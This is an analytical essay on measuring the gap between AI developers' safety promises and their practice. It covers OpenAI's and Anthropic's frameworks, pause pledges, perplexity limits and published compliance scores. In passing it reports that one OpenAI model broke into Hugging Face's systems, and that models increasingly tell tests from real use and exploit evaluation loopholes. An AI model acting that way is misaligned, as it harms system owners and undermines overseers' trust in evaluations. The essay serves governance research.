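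OpenAI's framework, for example, requires the company to apply safeguards that meet its "High" standard before releasing a model that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The framework does not express this standard as a number, so suppose it means blocking 95% of dangerous requests. Suppose also that a rival has released an equally capable model whose safeguards block 40%.

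On the upper reading, OpenAI has promised to block 95%, while on the lower reading it has adjusted its requirement and promises only to do better than 40%. If its released model actually blocks 80%, the model falls 15 points short of the first promise but exceeds the second by almost 40 points, so whether OpenAI has kept its commitment depends on which promise is in force.

Outsiders can partly check whether the lower standard applies, because OpenAI may use it only after publicly acknowledging the change. Without an announcement, the promise is still 95% and the implementation gap is 15 points. A competitor clause without such a requirement would be much harder to score, because a developer could miss its target and say afterwards that a rival's conduct had excused it.

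Now suppose an independent body sets the required level at 99%. On the upper reading, the ambition gap is 4 points and the implementation gap is 15, for a total of 19. On the lower reading, the ambition gap is about 59 points and OpenAI exceeds its promise by about 40, so the total is again 19. As with NDCs, the choice of reading only moves the shortfall between the two gaps, and the model's users face the same danger either way. An assessor should publish both readings and state which one currently applies.

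Even the upper reading may be vague. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but two honest assessors could disagree widely about how much that requires. The range between the readings covers uncertainty about rivals but not about what the words mean.

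Developers may also do more than the lower reading counts, so it is not a forecast. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to improve security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's steps as voluntary. An assessor who recorded only obligations would miss this delay, but counting it as an obligation would credit Anthropic with a promise it hasn't made.

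### OpenAI's first Critical model

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply its strictest threshold clause for the first time. Under its framework, a model has Critical cybersecurity capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems given only a general goal. When a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

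On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It introduced stricter security controls and paused the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them, while other work continued. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned training run using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

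OpenAI restarted that large run on 28 August. Four days later, it formally rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how strictly the promise is read. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra as soon as Critical capability looked likely, and it did not. A more lenient reading requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI set out stricter controls in the same announcement as its first warning, and it rated Astra Critical only after it considered the safeguards ready, so on this reading it may never have had to halt development fully.

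The lenient reading fits the wording better, but it weakens the clause, because a developer can avoid a halt by setting a standard when it needs one. The framework also leaves open whether a model that might be Critical triggers the halt, though it does require extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level. A tracker should record both readings and the dates rather than just label the episode "kept" or "broken".

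OpenAI separately paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The promise about Critical models did not clearly require this pause, because OpenAI was responding to an incident rather than a capability rating. Counting the pause as compliance with that promise would overstate the evidence that OpenAI follows its commitments, though leaving it out altogether would understate the company's caution.

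OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical capability. On 18 August, 11 days after the first warning about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. On 28 September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for the safety evidence it thinks developers should have before continuing a large training run. OpenAI was therefore making some of its most important decisions about Astra while the relevant rules were changing.

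### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

The largest known revision of a safety framework took effect on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The 2025 text described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. The original 2023 version included a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Neither promise depended on what other developers did.

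Version 3.0 split the old commitment into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of its competitors and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. The plans and recommendations can differ greatly. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its present ones. It recommends that the industry make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal such a model. This would probably require security close to "SL4", a demanding level defined by the research organisation RAND.

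Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful company also loses influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

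Anthropic also gave a practical reason for changing how it describes safeguards. Earlier versions defined "AI Safety Levels" with lists of required controls, which the company found too rigid for future models, whose risks it could not yet describe in detail. It now asks what sort of argument a developer should be able to make that a model is safe. This allows for better safeguards that nobody has invented yet, but it makes compliance harder to check, and Anthropic notes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

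Critics objected that Anthropic had changed the nature of its promise. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when it would be dangerous. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on competitors, it could have written that from the start. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, maintains that making such specific commitments was a mistake.

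The collective action argument is a good reason to make a pause conditional. But it does not change the earlier promise, which employees, customers or legislators may have relied on. An assessor can accept Anthropic's reasoning and still record that the company withdrew an unconditional promise.

The same revision added promises. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports and maintain its roadmap. If it justifies a decision to proceed largely by comparing its own risks with those of other developers, it must explain the comparison, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The revision therefore weakened the promise to pause but strengthened the promises about disclosure, and rating version 3.0 as simply better or worse would obscure this difference.

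The new competitor clauses restore only part of an obligation that applied in every situation under the 2025 text. They can seem generous when read alone, because each one adds an obligation that would not otherwise exist.

### The weakened pause pledges

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some cited their competitors' conduct. The institute's panel of seven reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

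The panel has a clear point of view. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Even so, anyone can confirm the finding about Anthropic by comparing its 2025 and 2026 texts. OpenAI's case is less stark because its 2025 framework still requires a halt at the Critical threshold, but also allows weaker safeguards if a rival goes first. "Weakened or voided" covers both cases, so a gap report would need to describe each company's change separately.

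As these companies retreated from pausing alone, some began to support a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. All of this support depended on an agreement that several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

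These statements amount to support for a worldwide halt on the upper reading and require nothing on the lower reading, because no such agreement exists. The range is as wide as it could be, so an assessor can infer almost nothing from the statements about what a company will do next year. A conditional NDC usually specifies an emissions target, which lets other governments work out what they would gain by funding it. A developer could make its pause pledge similarly useful by naming the companies that would have to join, the evidence it would accept from them and the length of the pause.

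### Keeping every version

When developers revise their frameworks this often, an assessor who reads only the latest version will miss broken and abandoned promises. For example, the first version of Anthropic's policy required new evaluations every three months, and Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it completed one set three days late. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests.

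Suppose Anthropic had finished its next evaluation after five months. It would have been a month early under the rules then in force and two months late under the original promise. The first score measures whether the company follows its current rules, and the second shows how far those rules have moved. A gap report should include both, because a company that can always rewrite its promises can get a perfect score on the first.

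The original promise is not always the better standard. Anthropic's first policy also called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. The company later concluded that it could not predict such a margin confidently with its techniques. Missing that target may reflect the limits of testing in 2023 more than a lack of care by the company, so the second score should appear with the developer's stated reason for the change.

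An assessor can treat the first version in which a developer made a promise as the original. Anthropic's promise to publish regular risk reports would therefore date from February 2026, with no earlier standard to compare against. If the policy changes during a project, the assessor should judge each decision by the version in force on that date. For a model that Anthropic trained in January 2026 and released in March, version 2.2 would apply to the training and version 3.0 to the release.

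An archive of safety commitments also needs to include each version of the definitions they rely on. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, after readers and further discussion exposed ambiguities. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway acceleration. The competitor clauses apply only to models above this threshold, so redefining it can change when Anthropic must delay, even if the clauses stay the same.

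Developers already do part of the archiving. Anthropic publishes its old policies, with marked-up copies that show many of the changes, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves goals that it has completed or substantially modified. One goal was to build an internal method that found ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, completed the goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the roadmap 13 days later. Without the archive, a reader who noticed the missing goal could not have told whether Anthropic had achieved or abandoned it.

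An assessor should still keep independent copies, because a company can reorganise or delete its own website. The archive AGORA, for example, holds a record of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the predecessor of the current version. The assessor should also record the date they first saw each text. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it could drop a promise without advance notice. A tracker that recorded the interval between a revision and the next deadline or model release would show whether a developer had changed a rule just before having to obey it.

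The archive must also cover more than one document per company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is among the categories for which its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. If a company moves a promise from its better-known document to another, an assessor who follows only the better-known one will wrongly record the promise as withdrawn.

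## Choosing a unit and a required level for AI safety

An archive of commitments records what developers have promised, but calculating a gap also requires a unit. Climate researchers express pledges, policies and goals in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. AI safety has no comparable unit, so an assessor would have to choose several measures, weight them and set a required level for each.

### How climate researchers add up different gases

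UNEP converts between gases by comparing their warming effects over 100 years, so a tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years, it would count as about 80.

The choice of period can reverse a comparison. Suppose one country cuts its methane emissions by 1 million tonnes and another cuts its carbon dioxide emissions by 50 million tonnes. The methane cut is equivalent to cutting 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, but 80 million tonnes over 20 years, so the first country has done more only over the shorter period. Which period to use depends on how much people care about warming in the next few decades compared with warming later on, and physics can't settle that. In 2018, governments agreed to use 100-year values for reporting under the Paris Agreement.

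The conversion works despite this value judgement because all the gases contribute to the same outcome, a warmer planet. They also mix throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne avoided in India does as much good as a tonne avoided in Brazil. Anyone who objects to the 100-year period can recalculate from the tonnage of each gas.

Safety measures do not contribute to one outcome in this way. Testing finds dangerous abilities, security protects the weights from theft, and reports let outsiders check the developer's work. Good reporting cannot make up for a stolen model. The value of one measure also depends on the others. If two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. The second filter lowers the miss rate by 9 percentage points when added to the first, but would lower it by 90 on its own. Neither filter stops a thief who runs the stolen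 model without them.

### A gap for each measure

Even without a common unit, an assessor can calculate a gap for each measure separately. Let R be the required level, P the level the developer has promised and A the actual or projected level. (P here corresponds to N, emissions under fully delivered pledges, in the climate calculation.) Then:

R − A = (R − P) + (P − A)

The first bracket is the ambition gap and the second is the implementation gap. For measures where a lower number is safer, such as failure rates, the assessor reverses each subtraction. The table applies the formula to an imaginary developer with invented figures.

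| Measure | R | P | A | Ambition gap | Implementation gap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commitments met | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Days from release to system card | 0 | 14 | 45 | 14 days | 31 days | 45 days |
| Share of deployments covered by a safeguard | 100% | 90% | 70% | 10 points | 20 points | 30 points |
| Safeguard failure rate under testing | 1% | 5% | 20% | 4 points | 15 points | 19 points |
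| Serious incidents a year | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Estimated chance of a catastrophe each year | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 15 in 10,000 | 19 in 10,000 |

Adding up the last column would be meaningless, since it contains days, incidents and probabilities.

Real developers rarely promise a number for most of these measures, so P is often missing. An assessor could set P equal to A, much as climate modellers may assume that a country without a new pledge will continue its current policies. The whole shortfall then counts as an ambition gap.

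### What the measures capture and how developers could game them

The share of commitments met is the easiest measure to explain, but it can't show that a promise is weak. A developer that makes a promise implies that it will keep it, so P is always 100% and the ambition gap is always zero. The score also depends on how finely the promises are divided. A developer that keeps eight promises out of ten scores 80%. If it splits one of the eight into five smaller promises and keeps them all, it scores 12 out of 14, or 86%, without doing anything new.

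Anyone can check how many days passed between a model's release and the publication of its system card. A developer could shorten this delay by publishing a card with little detail on release day, or by calling the release a "preview" and counting from a later date. If no card ever appears, the assessor has to count the days up to the date of the assessment, so the figure keeps growing. Models that a developer uses only internally have no release date, so the measure leaves them out, although some of them are more capable than any model on sale.

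Coverage depends heavily on what counts as a deployment. Suppose a developer filters its chat app, which handles 95% of its requests, but not the service it sells to other software companies. Coverage is 95% by requests and 50% by products. The developer would prefer the 95% figure, but someone looking for help with a weapon will go to the unfiltered service, so the 50% figure may be more informative.

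A safeguard's failure rate under testing comes closer to measuring protection, but it depends on who is attacking and for how long. A developer can get a low failure rate by hiring unimaginative testers, training its filter on the test questions, or blocking almost everything. An assessor would therefore also need to know how many harmless requests the filter refuses. When the model itself is tested, good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

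Incident counts record failures that occurred, whereas a failure rate under testing only suggests what might occur. But a developer that monitors its systems closely will find more incidents than one that does not, so comparing raw counts would make the careless developer look safer. Counts are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. A developer whose conduct creates a 10% chance of catastrophe each year still has a 73% chance of going three years without one.

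Residual risk, the chance of serious harm that remains after all safeguards, is what people ultimately care about. It is the closest equivalent to a tonne of emissions, because small probabilities roughly add up. If three developers each create an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, together they create a chance of about 3 in 1,000. But nobody can measure residual risk directly. Estimates depend on guesses about how many people will attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, so a developer can lower its estimate by guessing optimistically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, found that none of the twelve developers it assessed published probability or severity scores for the risks they model.

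### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a shared unit for a related quantity, model capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The essay includes OpenAI's scores, which the company had never published before.

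A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities q₁, q₂, … qₙ, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss". They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

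GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). These must be log-perplexities, since perplexity can't be lower than 1. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

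Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to current tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman endorsed perplexity as a measure of progress. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

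The gap formula would work with such a limit. If the safe limit for current monitoring tools were a loss of 0.75, a developer had promised to stop at 0.72 and its latest model had reached 0.70, the ambition gap would be 0.03 and the implementation gap 0.02. But both gaps would measure only excess capability. Two developers whose models had the same loss could have very different security and filters, and perplexity would not distinguish them.

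Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by its chief science officer. Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

His first objection is that loss doesn't measure what happens after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

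| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The other two objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. They could, with almost no effort, change their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. They might also shift effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to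 recent incidents.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch this trick, but subtler ones might require reading the training code and data, and in some cases it may be unclear whether a change counts as gaming.

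Loss per token also isn't directly comparable across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If a model's total loss on a word is 2, its loss per token is 1 when the word has two tokens and 0.5 when it has four. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. Larsen and colleagues agree that a third party could fairly easily test every company's models on a shared set of texts. Until someone does, readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves.

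Data on open models can help estimate how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If that ratio of 52% held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The ratio might not hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

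Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, as part of a larger set of rules. A flawed standard would slow development somewhat, and developers could amend it later. They worry more about an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds, then improve their models very quickly once it loosens. In a gap report, a developer's measured level could therefore stay the same for a year while the danger grew.

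Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, wants every leading developer to publish its scores, even if nobody can yet compare them across companies, because changes within one company's models are already informative. That seems right for a safety gap too. A developer's own failure rate, measured the same way each year, would be useful well before the industry agreed on a common test.

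### How weights decide a ranking

An assessor who wants to rank developers has to combine the measures. The usual method is to convert each one to a score out of 100, give it a weight and take the average. Suppose that two developers have these scores:

| | Testing | Security | Reporting | Equal weights | Security counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X | 90 | 30 | 75 | 65 | 56.25 |
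| Developer Y | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 62.5 |

X leads by 5 points if the three areas count equally. If security counts for half and the others for a quarter each, Y leads by 6.25. Y overtakes X when the weight on security passes about 41%, which is not far above a third. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much, and a developer that came second would have an incentive to argue for different weights.

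Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the scores are averaged. An ordinary average lets a score of 90 for testing offset a score of 30 for security. A geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, penalises a very low score more heavily. It gives X about 58.7 and Y about 59.4, so Y leads narrowly.

This also happens with real scores. SaferAI gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Anthropic scores 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, while OpenAI scores 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%. Anthropic comes first overall by 34% to 33%. If the first two areas counted for 30% each and the others for 20% each, OpenAI would lead by 32.6% to 32.1%.

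### One number or several

The best argument for a single number is that people use it. UNEP's gap is memorable, and a government cannot easily answer it by choosing a more flattering statistic. With ten measures, nearly every developer will lead on one and can publicize only that one. A composite score also forces the assessor to state how much each measure matters, whereas readers of a long table apply their own weights without noticing. Even an imperfect number gives critics something specific to improve. Before Anthropic published its loss curve, Mowshowitz complained that the company preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

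The case against a composite score is that it hides the trade-offs that matter most. Developer X could raise its equal-weight average from 65 to 70 by improving its reporting from 75 to 90, leaving its security at 30. Readers would see progress even though the model would be as easy to steal as before. A single measure also steers effort towards whatever it rewards, as Kaplan fears would happen with reinforcement learning.

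Anthropic favours several measures. Kaplan proposes tracking the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, instead of setting a limit based on loss alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

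Using more measures requires more data that only the developer holds. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

On balance, the publisher should present the separate gaps first, each in its own unit. If it also wants a headline score, it could use each developer's lowest score, which would be 30 for X and 50 for Y. This ignores progress in other areas, but it draws attention to each developer's weakest one. X, for example, could raise its headline score only by improving its security. The publisher could also include a weighted average if it gave the range of results under other plausible weights.

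### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI's study is the most detailed attempt so far to score safety frameworks. Its researchers assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. They then took weighted averages and published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate.

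The overall scores were low:

| Developer | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical framework that matched the best company score on each criterion. Using only clauses that already exist in companies' frameworks, it would score 54%, three times the median.

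The distance between the median and the ceiling was largest for governance (20% and 75%), perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from older industries. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The distance was smallest for analysing and evaluating risk (17% and 39%). Even the best clauses in this area were weak, which suggests that developers still have to invent much of what they need. Almost no framework described a way to discover kinds of risk that the company had not already listed.

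In the formula, these scores measure P, what companies have promised, and the researchers acknowledge that practice could be better or worse. For instance, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The criteria also measure whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company can score well for having capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to identify a dangerous model in time.

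Some of the scoring is subjective. Four researchers shared the work, and reasonable people might disagree about whether a clause deserves 25% or 50%. The study ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, while another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers attribute this difference to having scored only the frameworks, while others also count research and model cards. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The study discloses this, but a regular gap report would need a stricter rule about assessors who advise the companies they score.

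The scores are also out of date. The researchers gave Anthropic 34% based on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and they left the score unchanged after version 3.0 replaced that version in February 2026. Because the revision weakened some promises and strengthened others, a new score could be higher or lower.

### Where the required level could come from

The most principled source for R is a risk tolerance, the greatest chance of a given harm that a developer or society will accept. An assessor can work backwards from it, much as UNEP does from a temperature limit. Suppose the tolerance is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. Suppose also that 1,000 people a year seriously try to misuse a model, and that each attempt that gets past the safeguards has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Without safeguards, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 100. The safeguards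 must therefore stop 99% of attempts, so the required failure rate is 1%.

The required level is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. With 10,000 attempts a year, the required failure rate would be 0.1%, but nobody knows the actual number of attempts to within a factor of ten. Companies' own policies also provide little to start from. Every company in SaferAI's study scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, and most use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The study recommends that developers pair each level of danger with a measurable level of protection and use a risk model to explain why that protection is enough. This would at least let outsiders debate the assumptions.

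An assessor could borrow a tolerance from another industry instead of inventing one. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most that an industry should impose on a member of the public. These figures are evidence of what societies have accepted, but they are hard to apply to AI. AI has no natural equivalent of the flight hour, and a limit on one person's risk of death is far too loose for an event that could kill thousands. The aviation industry also learned from its accidents, which is a poor method for AI if the first accident might be irreversible.

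R would have more authority if it were set by law than if an assessor chose it, but current law mostly enforces P. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and a developer with a weak framework has less to violate. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to a required level because it sets criteria that a framework must meet. But those criteria mainly concern how a company manages risk, and an assessor could not derive a maximum failure rate from them.

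Peers' best practice is the only source that already provides numbers. With R at 54%, the median framework has an ambition gap of 36 points and Anthropic's has a gap of 20. A company can hardly call a clause impractical when a competitor has adopted it. But peers may all be doing too little. If R were 100% of SaferAI's criteria, which the researchers describe as aspirational, the median gap would be 82 points.

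The peer ceiling also falls if the leading company's score drops. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, and no other company scored above 25%. If Anthropic abolished the role, the ceiling for that criterion would drop to 25%, and every other company's gap would shrink even though its own practices hadn't changed.

For now, assessors should publish two gaps, as UNEP does for 1.5°C and 2°C. The first would be the distance to the best practice among peers, a gap developers could close soon. The second would be the distance to a level derived from a stated risk tolerance, with a wide range to reflect the assumptions. For the first gap, assessors should keep the highest score ever recorded on each criterion as the benchmark unless there is a published reason to lower it. If a company then dropped the clause that set the benchmark, its own gap would widen and other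 companies' gaps would stay the same.

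## Evidence on which commitments developers have kept

What developers actually do (A) is the hardest of the three quantities in the gap formula for outsiders to determine, because most of it happens inside the company. Developers publish their promises (P), and an assessor can choose the required level (R). To estimate A, researchers have mostly relied on what companies disclose, either checking it against a list of promises or asking experts to grade it. A 2026 dispute over one OpenAI model shows how hard it can be to decide whether a company broke even a single promise.

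### Scoring the White House commitments

Jennifer Wang of Brown University and three colleagues made the first comprehensive check of the 2023 White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on excerpts from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them.

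The 16 companies received 480 scores in total. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found public documents in which it showed that it had kept its promise, and 0 otherwise. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship model.

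| Company | Indicators met (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

(The paper lists Adobe at 37%, but its published averages work only if Adobe scored 50%.)

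The companies' mean score was 53%. Those that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect the commitments suited the first group's business better. For example, a company that mostly builds products on other firms' models has few model weights of its own to protect.

Scores also varied widely between commitments. The lowest was 17%, for the security of model weights. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three indicators each. The paper's results section gives the overall score as 22.9%, but the scores for individual companies support the 17% in its abstract.

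The highest average score was 92%, for watermarking or otherwise marking AI-generated sound and images. Half of the companies got full marks because they did not make models that produce either, so the commitment hardly applied to them. Leaving out their 32 scores on this commitment would lower the overall mean from 53% to 50%.

Some of the other positive scores are generous. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against the same goal. For instance, Meta met the indicator on protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

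The scoring also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Two people who each gave a 1 at random 53% of the time would agree on about half the scores, so the actual agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team settled the other 117 scores by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as to "advance privacy", which nobody had defined.

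### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not prove the company broke its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. A company might protect its weights well but say little about it to avoid helping attackers.

The mean of 53% is therefore a minimum, provided that every positive score is right. Call the share of promises with public evidence s, and the share of the remaining promises that companies kept without showing it u. Then:

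true fulfilment = s + u(1 − s)

If companies kept none of the promises without a positive score, true fulfilment is 53%. If they kept half of them, it is about 77%, and if they kept them all, it is 100%. The study's data are consistent with all three cases. If a tenth of the positive scores were wrong, the minimum would fall from 53% to 48%.

The range is widest for the companies that publish least. OpenAI's true fulfilment rate is between 83% and 100%, and Apple's is between 13% and 100%. Apple could have kept more of its promises than OpenAI, though that is hard to believe. For weight security across all 16 companies, the range of 17% to 100% is so wide that it provides almost no information.

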